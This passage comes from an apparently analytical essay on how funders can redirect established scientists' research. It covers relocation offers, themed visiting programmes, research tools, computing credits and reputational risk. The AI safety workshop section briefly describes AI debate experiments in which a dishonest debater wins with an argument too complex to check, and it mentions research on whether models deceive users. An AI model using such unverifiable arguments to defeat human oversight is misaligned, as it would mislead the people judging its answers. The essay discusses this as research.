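Scientists who changed direction published nearly as much but received far fewer citations, much as Hill and colleagues found for researchers who switch topics. Those with more new collaborators tended to publish more and be cited more. This may be partly because someone who writes more papers will usually have more new co-authors.

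Almost all of the roughly 440,000 observations behind these figures come from scientists without the award, so the figures describe what scientists in general lose by changing direction. They don't show whether the award made a change more likely, because the main analysis does not compare how often recruits and other scientists took up new topics. Huang and colleagues suggest that universities give recruits more time before the tenure decision. A funder who wanted recruits to change subject would have even more reason to give them that time.

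Campus France says that scientists recruited through the French programme will come "to continue their work". One of them, the polymer chemist Damien Guironnet, left the University of Illinois for a laboratory in Grenoble in February 2026. In an interview for CNRS Chimie's *Choose France for Science*, he said that he was already preparing to return when the programme opened, because a sabbatical in Switzerland had reminded him and his family of what they liked about living in Europe. The American funding situation was a further reason. The equipment he received roughly matches what he had in Illinois, so he can continue his research. His new colleagues specialise in sugar-based molecules, which he calls an inspiration for his own work on synthetic ones. His subject may therefore drift towards theirs, though the award does not require it.

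A relocation offer can even prevent a change of subject. Suppose a climate scientist in the United States loses her grant. Retraining for a subject that American agencies still fund would leave her \$40,000 better off than doing nothing, after the cost of switching. Moving to Europe to continue her climate research would leave her only \$10,000 better off, because moving is expensive. Without help, she changes subject. If a European programme adds \$60,000 to the value of moving, she moves and keeps her research agenda.

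When a climate scientist moves to France, the programme has succeeded for France, which gains a researcher without having to persuade anyone to take up the subject. Governments can change what their country studies by choosing whom to admit, without changing how many people in the world work on each problem. Hallam's foundation cares about the world total, so it would gain nothing by paying an epidemiologist to move from New York to Paris unless she would otherwise have stopped studying infections.

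The foundation might do better to follow China's example and approach postdocs who are about to open their first laboratory. They have to settle on an agenda anyway, and Huang and colleagues consider some change of direction unavoidable at that stage. A start-up package for a laboratory on hospital infections would reach them when they have the least to give up. However, they would not yet be eminent, and some established professors refused China's money, which suggests that the same package would be much less likely to persuade Hallam.

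## Visiting programmes built around one theme

A professor who accepts a relocation package has to give up her post, which seems to be why many of the strongest candidates refused China's offer. Scientists who join a visiting programme return to the same job afterwards. An institute picks a theme, invites a few dozen people for a week, a month or a semester, gives them desks in one building and leaves them mostly free to talk. If the foundation paid for a programme on hospital infections, Hallam could find out whether the subject suited her before committing to it.

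### Who comes, for how long and at what cost

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, California, builds each semester around one or two themes. Its *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026* (2025) lists "Spectral Theory Beyond Graphs" and "Pseudorandomness and High-dimensional Expanders" for that autumn. Themes this narrow give visitors a common vocabulary from the first day, but researchers from other fields may not realise they are welcome.

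The scientists who run a programme often propose its theme. At the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics, a separate institute in Stony Brook, New York, an organising committee chooses the scope and suggests whom to invite, according to the centre's *Call for Proposals*. The centre supports four to six programmes a year, each lasting between a month and a semester, and can host 15–20 visitors per programme at a time. Visitors stay four weeks by default, and the centre discourages stays of less than two weeks, according to its *Program Organizer Information*. The foundation would therefore have to start by finding a few respected scientists who want to run a programme on infections.

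Institutes pay for the visit but don't pay extra for results. SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley called MSRI until 2022, covers lodging, meals and travel for the small groups in one of its programmes, and offers childcare grants. SCGP provides housing, cheaper meals and some travel money. Professors who stay for a whole semester also need time away from teaching, which they usually get by taking a sabbatical or finding someone to pay for a substitute.

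Institutes publish little about what each visitor costs, so this budget for Hallam is made up. A substitute teacher might cost \$30,000, four months' rent \$16,000 and travel \$2,000, or \$48,000 in all. That is 3% of the \$1.6 million in expected grant value needed to move an NIH applicant by one standard deviation, according to Myers's thesis. The sums aren't directly comparable, because the \$48,000 pays only for a trial. But a semester among epidemiologists would lower Hallam's switching cost, and she would give up almost no freedom, because nobody would assign her a project.

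Long-term visitors to the Simons Institute must be active researchers in the field and past their postdoctoral years, according to the institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (2026), so an established scientist from another field might not get in. She would probably find it easier to attend one of the short workshops that the institute holds during a semester. SLMath does more to mix newcomers with specialists, but at a junior level, by giving each postdoctoral fellow a research mentor for a programme of one or two semesters.

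### A week at the American Institute of Mathematics

The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), now at Caltech, designs its workshops so that participants leave with new problems. Donaldson, Farmer and colleagues (2024), who all work there, describe the method in *AIM*. About a year ahead, the organisers name the open questions they want to tackle and list about 22 people to invite. Roughly a quarter of the participants come through open applications, bringing the group to around 30.

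There are two talks each morning. The organisers ask speakers to explain a tool or an idea that the group needs, and leave the talks for the last two days unscheduled until they see where the week is heading. On Monday afternoon the whole group spends about three hours listing open problems. People propose problems from their seats, others refine them, and only a moderator may write on the board. A session produces between 8 and 38 problems.

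On the other afternoons, the participants split into groups of four to six by voting twice on about ten problems. In the first round, participants vote for every problem they would be happy to work on. In the second round, each participant has one vote, and the organisers start with the problem that got the fewest votes in the first round. If three people choose a problem, they become a group. Someone who votes alone gets the vote back.

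Donaldson and colleagues say they can't explain why this works so well, but the order of voting in the second round probably helps. Suppose four people like a problem about how hospitals should share scarce isolation rooms, and 20 like a famous one. The four have to decide whether to vote for the isolation-room problem before the famous one comes up. Hallam, who knows a lot about allocating scarce things, risks nothing by raising her hand, since she can vote again if nobody joins her. If the organisers started with the famous problem, all four might use their votes on it.

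AIM calls a workshop successful if most participants start on new problems, typically with new collaborators, and keep working on them long after the week ends. That is close to redirection, although the new problems may differ only slightly from the old ones. More than 5,000 mathematicians have attended a workshop, but Donaldson and colleagues don't report how many continued the work they started there.

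The American Institute of Mathematics gives an award for the best paper to come out of one of its activities. The 2023 award went to Terence Tao, one of the world's most eminent mathematicians, and four co-authors for a paper that grew out of a 2018 workshop. Tao and several of the others had already published on closely related questions, so the workshop probably helped them advance a subject they had already chosen.

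### What former visitors report

SLMath has published an unusually detailed evaluation, *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023*, for which McClain surveyed all 220 people who had held its fellowships in those years. Of these, 154 replied.

| Former fellows' answers | Result |
|---|---|
| The fellowship helped "significantly" or "a great deal" to develop new research directions | 68.8% |
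| It helped to that extent in getting a new or better position | 53.9% |
| New co-authors gained, median for each year's group | 0 to 3 |
| In touch with their mentor at least every couple of months | 22% |
| Never in touch with their mentor | 18% |

The summary at the front is more positive than the survey results. It reports that 87% of respondents called the fellowship crucial in securing a position, but that figure seems to include everyone who did not answer "not at all".

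The 68.8% is the most relevant number for the foundation, but it is hard to interpret because McClain had no comparison group. Fellows were on average two years past their doctorates, a stage when mathematicians look for new directions wherever they work. Tripodi and colleagues found that about two thirds of American academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure. Their measure came from publications and McClain's from opinions, so the match may be a coincidence, but their result shows that a figure of this size could arise without a visiting programme.

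About a fifth of all the papers that fellows in the four oldest groups had ever published came from their work at the institute, which is a lot for a stay of one or two semesters. But the fellows already specialised in the programme's theme or something near it, so the papers may have continued research they were already doing.

Other institutes rely on anecdotes. IMSI (2026), a mathematics and statistics institute in Chicago, describes two people who visited as doctoral students. Joe Jackson says that problems he began there have become a primary focus of his research. Gökçe Dayanıklı, who works on the mathematics of incentives, gave a talk there on using incentives to slow epidemics. Hallam could make a similar move, but IMSI chose both examples because they had gone well.

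The National Research Council's *U.S. Research Institutes in the Mathematical Sciences* (1999) describes more dramatic cases. In the mid-1980s MSRI deliberately ran two programmes side by side, and the Council credits this with bringing Vaughan Jones, who studied operator algebras, together with researchers in topology. Jones went on to find a new way of telling knots apart, which helped win him a Fields Medal. The Council also credits a Minnesota institute with helping to build a community of mathematicians in materials science that grew more than fivefold in ten years. Its evidence was the committee's own experience and comments it had invited. One mathematician who spent 25 days at MSRI wrote of getting encouragement there for an "emerging interest in a new field", so this person, like the Swedish applicants, was already moving towards a new field.

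AIM could get better evidence, at little expense, of whether its week-long workshops give people new problems that they keep working on. It could compare what accepted and rejected applicants published over the next five years. It already keeps lists of papers that come out of its workshops, and its open applications presumably leave it with the names of people it turned away. The comparison would be imperfect, since organisers pick the applicants they think will fit best.

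### Experiments with who meets whom

Other researchers have measured the effects of meetings that scientists did not choose. Boudreau and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School who were interested in a new grant to 90-minute sessions for sharing ideas. Two researchers from the same session had a 0.28% chance of applying for the grant together, compared with 0.16% for two from different sessions.

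That is a rise of 75%, but from a tiny base. A workshop of 30 people contains 435 possible pairs. If each pair's chance rose by 0.12 percentage points, the organisers could expect about half an extra joint application:

$$435 \times 0.0012 \approx 0.5$$

Hallam would be in 29 of those pairs, and so would have a 3.5% chance of an extra application with somebody. This is probably a low estimate, because a week of shared work should have a much larger effect than 90 minutes. But the Harvard effect was larger for pairs in the same specialty, and Hallam's specialty would be different from everyone else's.

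Christian Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied a much longer exposure, and his evidence is the most useful because he also measured topics. The Jussieu campus in Paris moved its laboratories for years while workers removed asbestos. Available space largely determined where each laboratory went, so its new neighbours were nearly random. Laboratories that came to share a location became 3.5 times as likely to collaborate, and they grew more alike in their topics and in the literature they cited.

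Laboratories that had been neighbours went on collaborating at about the same rate after the moves later separated them, but their research became less similar. This suggests that Hallam would keep the epidemiologists she met on a visiting programme as co-authors after going home, but that her own agenda would drift back towards that of the economists down the corridor. The laboratories in Paris had been neighbours for much longer than a semester, so a short visit might not even lead to lasting collaborations.

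Conferences are shorter still, and one cancellation shows how they affect collaboration. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at the last minute, after it had printed the programme. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) compared the people who would have attended with participants in a similar political science meeting that went ahead. The cancellation reduced a person's chance of later writing a paper with another participant by about 16%. Because a storm caused the cancellation, selection can't explain the result. But these political scientists already shared a field, and a new co-author does not imply a new topic.

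Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied the Gordon Research Conferences, which bring together small groups of scientists for about a week in a secluded place and are the closest match to an AIM workshop. They found that attending made scientists more likely to collaborate with other attendees. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hurricane because people choose whether to go to a Gordon conference.

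In all these studies, meeting created collaborations. Only Catalini's also covers what people study, and there the effect lasted while the neighbours stayed. This is a reason for foundations to spend less on single semesters and more on bringing the same people back. AIM has a programme like this for teams of four to six, who work together for a week and may return for a second and third week in later years.

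### Workshops for newcomers to AI safety

Organisers of AI safety programmes have mostly tried to show outsiders where to start. The mathematicians who ran the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme in late 2025, wrote that many colleagues "want to contribute, but lack a clear entry point". They aimed to draw up guiding questions with experts' help, and held a session on making sense of the different alignment agendas.

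Many of the speakers already worked on AI alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, led seven sessions, and Marcus Hutter, a past winner of the AI Alignment Prize, gave two lectures. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser came from a more distant field. She spoke about verifying the output of language models with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, so she could apply a tool she already had to the new subject.

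The Simons Institute ran a special programme on large language models during the academic year 2024–25, which it announced in *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Summer 2024, Fall 2024, and Spring 2025* (2023). In April 2025 it held a workshop with IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, on how to keep a superintelligent model safe. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* describes the workshop's flavour as "futuristic". The organisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was already one of the best-known advocates of AI safety. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports that the workshop brought together leading researchers, but this does not show what they did afterwards.

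Theorists can also meet the subject at conferences they already attend. In June 2026 the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of their main conferences, hosted a three-day workshop on trustworthy AI. The organisers complained in STOC's *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* that generative AI had advanced largely without using the foundations that theoretical computer scientists had built.

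The most deliberate attempt to recruit outsiders was a conference in London from 29 to 31 October 2025, organised by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a non-profit that runs workshops on AI safety. It was part of the Alignment Project, which also gives grants. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, advertised it on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In his post, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), he wrote that attendance was by invitation, that the institute would pay some travel costs, and that it wanted experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification, including people who had never worked on safety.

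Edmund Lau, a researcher at the institute, wrote up Irving's keynote in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving argued that alignment has had only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches, so an idea from another discipline could matter a great deal. He pointed to public-key cryptography, which rests on a few core ideas about operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. He also asked people to state problems in the language of each discipline, in line with the institute's plan.

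Irving later described an example of the kind of problem he had in mind to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Two AIs are trained to debate, and a human who can't check the answer directly rewards whichever is more convincing. The aim is for the honest debater to win. But in OpenAI experiments with human debaters arguing over physics problems, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even if the honest debater suspected there was one. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and a complexity theorist can work on the problem without first learning how to train a language model.

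There is little evidence on whether the London conference changed anyone's research agenda. Two weeks afterwards, Irving (2025) wrote that the goal had been to mix experienced people with newcomers, and that the conference had "hopefully" helped to create new lines of research. No one seems to have published a study of the participants' later work.

The speakers whose talks are public already worked on alignment. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, for example, was already presenting results on how hard alignment is in principle (Nayebi 2025, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*). Irving has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligent AI. FAR.AI has run alignment workshops since February 2023, when 80 leading machine learning researchers attended the first one. As evidence of their effect, FAR.AI's *Past Events* offers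 testimonials, including one from Google DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment, who already worked in the field.

A count of the London newcomers' papers would mean little before late 2028, because the Swedish applicants' shift towards the funder's topic grew for about three years. The organisers know which guests were new to alignment and could compare them with newcomers who accepted an invitation but had to cancel.

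The same uncertainty applies to a week-long workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, on interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour. IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* lists Tao and a staff member at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, among the organisers. On the opening day, 31 August 2026, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, spoke about the conjecture that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, called finding such explanations for neural networks one of the most important contributions mathematics could make to AI safety. The same day, Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, offered concrete open problems from work at Anthropic. Tao gave the closing talk. Organising the workshop shows that Tao takes the subject seriously,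 but it requires far less time than changing his research agenda.

A real move to a new field can take much longer, as it has for Scott Aaronson, who spoke at the London conference by video. He had spent most of about 25 years on quantum computing before he took a two-year leave to work on alignment at OpenAI, and he now has a three-year grant to build a group at the University of Texas. Even so, he describes himself in *Theory and AI Alignment* as "moonlighting" in the field.

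## Tools, computing power and collaborators as inducements

A scientist who returns from a visiting programme with a new interest may lack the data, equipment or knowledgeable colleagues to pursue it at home. A funder can supply these directly, which may persuade her to change topics when the same sum in cash would not.

### Why a tool can work where cash does not

In the rule for Hallam's decision, cash adds to her gains and a tool reduces her switching cost. A dollar of either would have the same effect if she always did what she promised, but she can also relabel her work. In the earlier example, a real move to hospital infections left her \$170,000 worse off, while continuing with auctions under a new title left her \$50,000 better off. Extra pay raises both figures equally, so relabelling remains the better choice for her however much the foundation offers. A tool that is useful only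 for studying infections increases her payoff from a real move but not from relabelling.

Suppose the foundation gives her cleaned records from 50 hospitals and software that simulates outbreaks, which together cut her switching cost by \$150,000. It also finds her a respected epidemiologist as a co-author, and she values the access and reputation this brings at another \$80,000.

| Offer | Real move to infections | Relabelled auctions |
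|---|---|---|
| Original offer | −\$170,000 | +\$50,000 |
| With \$230,000 more pay | +\$60,000 | +\$280,000 |
| With tools and a co-author worth \$230,000 | +\$60,000 | +\$50,000 |

The honest move wins narrowly in the last row, and only because the tools don't help with auctions. A faster computer would help with both subjects, so it would work much like cash. Tools also have an advantage over pay that the table leaves out, because Hallam would still have the software and know how to use it after the grant and its pay ended.

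Funders rarely hand out tools at random, so the best evidence comes from two occasions when a research tool suddenly became easier to get for reasons outside most scientists' control.

### Engineered mice

Medical researchers use mice with altered genes to study diseases such as cancer. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two important kinds of these mice, and academics had to accept its conditions to use them. Late in the decade the NIH reached agreements that made access cheaper and easier for academics. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used difference in differences to compare research on the mice before and after the agreements.

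Aghion's lecture slides on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), set out two opposing views of openness. On the "appropriability" view, a line of research pays off only once its applied stage is complete, so weaker patents should discourage people from starting. On the "control rights" view, academics choose their own projects, and cheaper access should lead them to try more.

The results favoured the second view. Pollock explains in a blog post, also called *Of Mice and Academics*, that the study relied on links between particular papers and particular mice, which let the economists follow the research that built on each one. Furman and Teodoridis (2020) report in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* that research citing the mice rose by 22–43%. New researchers started using the mice, and Murray and colleagues attribute the growth to a wider range of research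 paths.

The result is encouraging for funders because nobody paid these newcomers to change anything. But the study tracked mice and the papers that used them, so a newcomer to one mouse may have studied the same disease in another mouse the year before. The wider range of research paths could also be a drawback for a funder who wants one problem solved, because scientists given open access to a tool might use it for 20 others.

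### A games accessory in the laboratory

The second occasion drew in people from more distant fields. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a \$150 sensor that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Engineers who wanted computers to track movement in three dimensions had been using cameras that cost \$10,000–\$20,000 and writing a lot of the software themselves. The Kinect spared them much of that work.

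Adafruit, an electronics company, offered \$2,000 to the first person to publish software connecting Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox games console, to other devices. Microsoft had not intended the Kinect to be used this way and at first threatened to involve the police. A Spanish undergraduate who did not own the console won within a week. No one has shown that the prize redirected the winner's research, but it gave thousands of other people a new tool.

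Furman and Teodoridis used the surprise to study researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. They used software to sort papers from 2007 to 2014 into about 50 topics a year. They looked at 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before the Kinect and 9,590 who first did so afterwards. They matched each group with other researchers who had published at a similar rate, on a similar range of subjects and with similar numbers of co-authors. They also matched the newcomers on how closely their co-authors were connected to motion sensing.

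| Change compared with matched researchers | Already in motion sensing | New to motion sensing | New, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | +9% | +65% | +36% |
| Different topics covered in a year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| New topics since the previous year, weighted by distance | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors | +5% | +59% | +30% |

One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began using audio and video together to detect seizures in infants. A researcher already in the field adapted image software to diagnose malaria.

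Furman and Teodoridis define the newcomers by what they did after the Kinect arrived, so the group's striking results may partly reflect who was selected into it. Suppose each paper anyone wrote after 2010 had a 2% chance of involving motion sensing. Someone who wrote 20 papers would have a 33% chance of counting as a newcomer, and someone who wrote four would have an 8% chance. The group would then contain unusually productive people even if the Kinect had no effect. Matching on earlier output can't remove this bias, because the difference arises later. The Swedish applicants pose a similar problem, because they may already have been changing direction when they applied.

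The results for people already in motion sensing are more trustworthy, because they had joined that group before the launch, but the effect is small, at about a quarter of an extra topic a year. Among authors appearing in the database for the first time, the share with a paper on motion sensing rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014, a figure that doesn't depend on matching. Other advances in computer vision may have contributed to the rise, and newcomers to publishing are much easier to attract than established professors.

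Furman and Teodoridis can't fully separate the effect of the low price from that of needing less expertise. They think expertise mattered more, partly because both rich and poorer universities gained highly cited papers on motion sensing. If they are right, a foundation should focus less on buying Hallam expensive equipment and more on building something that lets her skip two years of training.

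### What an eminent collaborator is worth

A colleague who already knows the subject can also spare a newcomer some of that training, and a visit is one way to meet such a colleague. The colleague's contribution is hard to measure because good scientists tend to work with each other. Sudden deaths can help researchers estimate it, since they end collaborations for reasons unrelated to how well the work was going.

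Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent academics who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. MIT News reports that the study covered 8,220 co-authors, and that output fell more for those whose subjects overlapped more with the deceased academic's.

If Hallam writes four papers a year, a loss of 5–8% is one paper every three to five years. That is a modest value for a famous collaborator, but it may not apply to her. Most of the co-authors already knew their fields and had other people to work with, whereas Hallam would depend on her epidemiologist to learn the subject. But she would start with almost no overlap, and co-authors with little overlap lost the least. The study also measured how much people published, so it can't show whether a star had drawn them to the subject.

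Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, followed the subfields of 452 life scientists who died early. After a star's death, collaborators published far fewer papers in the subfield, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Stars therefore seem to keep their collaborators working on a subject and some outsiders away from it. A foundation that recruits a famous epidemiologist might gain that person's co-authors but discourage a few mathematicians from working on the subject.

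### How much computing power academics have

For AI research, the most obvious tool is computing power. Researchers train and run AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that are expensive and often scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers over the internet. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models released that year.

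Hao, Huang and colleagues analysed thousands of papers on large AI models from eight leading conferences and surveyed 229 first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). The median paper used four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few projects used enormous numbers. Only pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, needed significantly more GPUs than other work. About 13% of the papers were on pre-training, while nearly half studied how finished models run.

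The typical academic therefore has about as many GPUs as the typical paper needs. Four may be enough for most good questions, or researchers may be choosing questions that fit four GPUs. Any survey of published papers omits the projects that people never started.

Interviews give some evidence for the second explanation. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, found that access to models considerably influenced which agendas researchers chose. Some had dropped agendas that required models they couldn't get, such as work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems. The lack of access moved them away from the work safety funders want. Anyone can now download better models, so some of those projects may have become possible.

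More computing power doesn't guarantee better research. Hao and colleagues found that papers using more of it tended to receive more citations, but some influential papers came from institutions with little computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), an analysis of papers from leading conferences on language processing, reached a similar conclusion.

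### What companies and governments offer

AI companies now give outside researchers credits to use their models. Some credits are only for safety research. OpenAI offers up to \$1,000, valid for a year, for work on subjects including alignment and misuse. Anthropic offers free credits for safety and alignment research. Both programmes cover only publicly available models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to \$50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

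Much larger programmes support science in general. Anthropic offers up to \$50,000 in credits per project. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, OpenAI promises free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers. Google is giving up to 200 European scientists access to its models and \$3 million in computing credits, according to Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026), or \$15,000 each if 200 scientists share the credits equally.

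General programmes like these act much like cash in the rule for Hallam's decision, because an AI assistant is as useful for auctions as for infections. It may be more useful for auctions, since Anthropic said in August 2026 that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional queries in biology because the answers could also help someone do harm. A free seat might therefore make Hallam's old subject more attractive than the foundation's.

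Governments offer computing power as well. Allen and Taufer report that the US pilot for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded \$35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. Governments, companies and foundations jointly back the Alignment Project, which bundles computing power and expert advice with its grants.

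Access to unreleased models or a company's internal systems is harder to get. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but Huo reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared to be much more restrictive.

The credits come with conditions. OpenAI asks applicants to read its policy on sharing and publishing results, and its ordinary usage rules still apply. Researchers whose accounts it suspends during safety work have to appeal. Recipients of Anthropic's science credits must take part in surveys and interviews, and let the company use their names and photographs in advertising. Anthropic chooses the recipients and can cancel the programme at its sole discretion. Its rules for the credits do not give it a right to review papers before publication. A company would have more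 reason to seek that right when researchers see an unreleased model, since their papers could reveal trade secrets or ways to misuse the model.

Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared the public terms of ten access programmes. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported nothing about how much recipients used it or what they achieved. Recipients may also need their university's permission. Lavinda, a chemist, had won a 25-seat plan for her research team, but her university required approval even for free AI tools. She sent a request, received an automated ticket, and still had no answer eighteen days later. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it does show that counting awards is a poor way to measure access, because a recipient may still be waiting to use one.

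None of these programmes has published evidence on whether recipients changed subject. OpenAI may have the data to compare what recipients and unsuccessful applicants publish over the next few years. It received more than 13,000 applications for its first 10,000 ChatGPT seats and chose among eligible applicants by lottery, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The comparison would become less informative as unsuccessful applicants got seats in later rounds, and it would measure only the effect of a general tool.

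### Problems that need the best models and problems that do not

The value of access depends on the question a scientist would take up. The table draws on Bucknall and Trager's account of what different kinds of AI research require, with theoretical work added for comparison.

| Kind of work | Access it requires | Where a researcher can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Proving which answers a training method rewards | None | Not needed |
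| Measuring how a model responds to many prompts | Automated use of the model, often after some extra training | Company credits or an open-weight model |
| Explaining how a model produces its behaviour | Ability to inspect and change its internal workings | Usually an open-weight model |
| Studying behaviour found only in the most capable models | Use of those models, sometimes including their internal workings | The companies that built them |

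Allen and Taufer list theory among the kinds of research with modest computing needs, so computing credits would do little to attract the complexity theorists whom the UK AI Security Institute wants. Theorists now use AI models to look for proofs, but the models help just as much with theorems unrelated to alignment. A theorist may need a co-author who can explain which assumptions about AI systems are realistic, in addition to the well-defined problems that the institute plans to supply.

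Access to the newest models may matter more than salary to an experimental computer scientist who wants to know whether those models deceive their users. No university can supply this access, but a company can at little cost. A tool should be most persuasive in this case, though access probably appeals most to people who already study AI.

### Dependence on the companies

Critics object that such access makes researchers dependent on the companies they are supposed to examine. Suppose a professor spends three years building a research group around one company's unreleased models. If she then finds something that would embarrass the company, publishing it could end her access and her students' projects. Even if the company never threatens her, she may see this risk and choose safer questions.

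The terms give this worry some basis. Anthropic alone decides which accounts qualify for its discounted plan, and it can refuse or revoke the plan for any that do not. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the research. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models after a US export-control order, which also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. That would include many members of American university laboratories. The suspension later ended, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. None of this shows that researchers have softened their findings to keep access, and such softening would be very hard to detect.

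Defenders of these programmes can reply that most researchers have an alternative. Hao and colleagues found that academics most often used open-weight models, which a company can't take back once someone has downloaded them. Losing \$1,000 of credits for a public model would hardly stop a professor from publishing, since she could buy the same access herself. And if researchers refused all help from companies, the public would know even less about the most capable models.

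The reply works well for theory and for most laboratory work on smaller models. It is much weaker for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, which researchers can get only from the companies that built them. Bucknall and Trager suggest that companies offer a research service with stable versions of each model, so that outsiders can repeat an experiment after a newer version comes out. A foundation could also buy credits from the companies and choose the recipients itself. A company could still close an account, but researchers would no longer need to please it to get credits.

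## Topics that harm a scientist's standing

A scientist would lose her colleagues' respect by working on some topics, even if a funder supplied every tool she needed. The rule for Hallam's decision includes this loss of reputation, and her table contains guesses of \$5,000 for electricity auctions and \$50,000 for hospital infections. Three studies have measured how scientists respond when a topic, or a connection to particular colleagues, becomes risky. They mostly show scientists leaving a subject, whereas the foundation wants Hallam to enter one, but the same fears could keep her out.

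### How a topic costs a scientist

Suppose Hallam expects to apply for two other grants over the next five years, each worth \$150,000 to her. Reviewers in economics wonder whether someone who writes about bacteria is still serious about auctions, and her chance of winning each grant falls from 40% to 30%. Her expected loss is

$$2 \times 0.10 \times 150{,}000 = 30{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

Fewer invitations and weaker doctoral applicants might cost her another \$20,000, which brings the total to the \$50,000 in her table. If she also saw a 5% chance that hostile politicians would end work worth \$1 million to her, that would add an expected loss of \$50,000 and double her total to \$100,000.

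Because the 5% is her own estimate, a scare can change what she studies even if nobody loses a grant. The loss can also outlast the foundation's money, since reviewers may still hold the work against her after the five years end. Tenure reduces the harm, because she has no more promotions to win, but it doesn't protect her grants or her colleagues' opinion of her.

Some academics want to punish colleagues for their research. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9–25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten contested conclusions in the survey. These surveys concern findings that colleagues might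 consider harmful, so they provide little evidence about subjects that colleagues merely find odd, where the penalty would be a lukewarm reference or a lower score from a reviewer.

### Economists and the flagged words

In early 2025 US agencies, including the NSF, began screening research documents and grant applications for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis". The list was unofficial, and using a listed word did not automatically end a grant, but newspapers published the list and many academics took it as words to avoid. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) studies how economists responded in their working papers, the drafts they circulate before journal review. The government does not control the content of these papers.

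Rohner and his co-authors called a university exposed if the federal government funded a larger share of its research than at the median US university. A paper counted as exposed if at least half its authors worked at such universities. The share covers every field, so an economist could be exposed because the university's medical school depends on NIH grants. The sample had 7,621 exposed papers and 7,401 other American papers, dated from January 2020 to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to check each flagged word in context, because "equity" can mean shares in a company and "race" can mean a contest.

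The two groups had moved in parallel before 2025. Afterwards, the share of exposed papers that used a flagged word about gender, race or the environment in the abstract fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the others. About 11% of all papers in the study used such a word, so the share fell by roughly a quarter if exposed papers were typical. The absolute number is small, at about 50 fewer exposed papers with a flagged word if exposed papers appeared at a steady pace.

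The size of the effect depends heavily on how it is measured. In a February 2026 version, Rohner and colleagues reported a fall of 7.5 points, nearly three times the current estimate. That version covered fewer papers and defined exposure by a university's reliance on the NSF alone. In the current version, the fall shrinks to 1.2 points, and could be due to chance, when each economist is classified by their own university rather than the team's.

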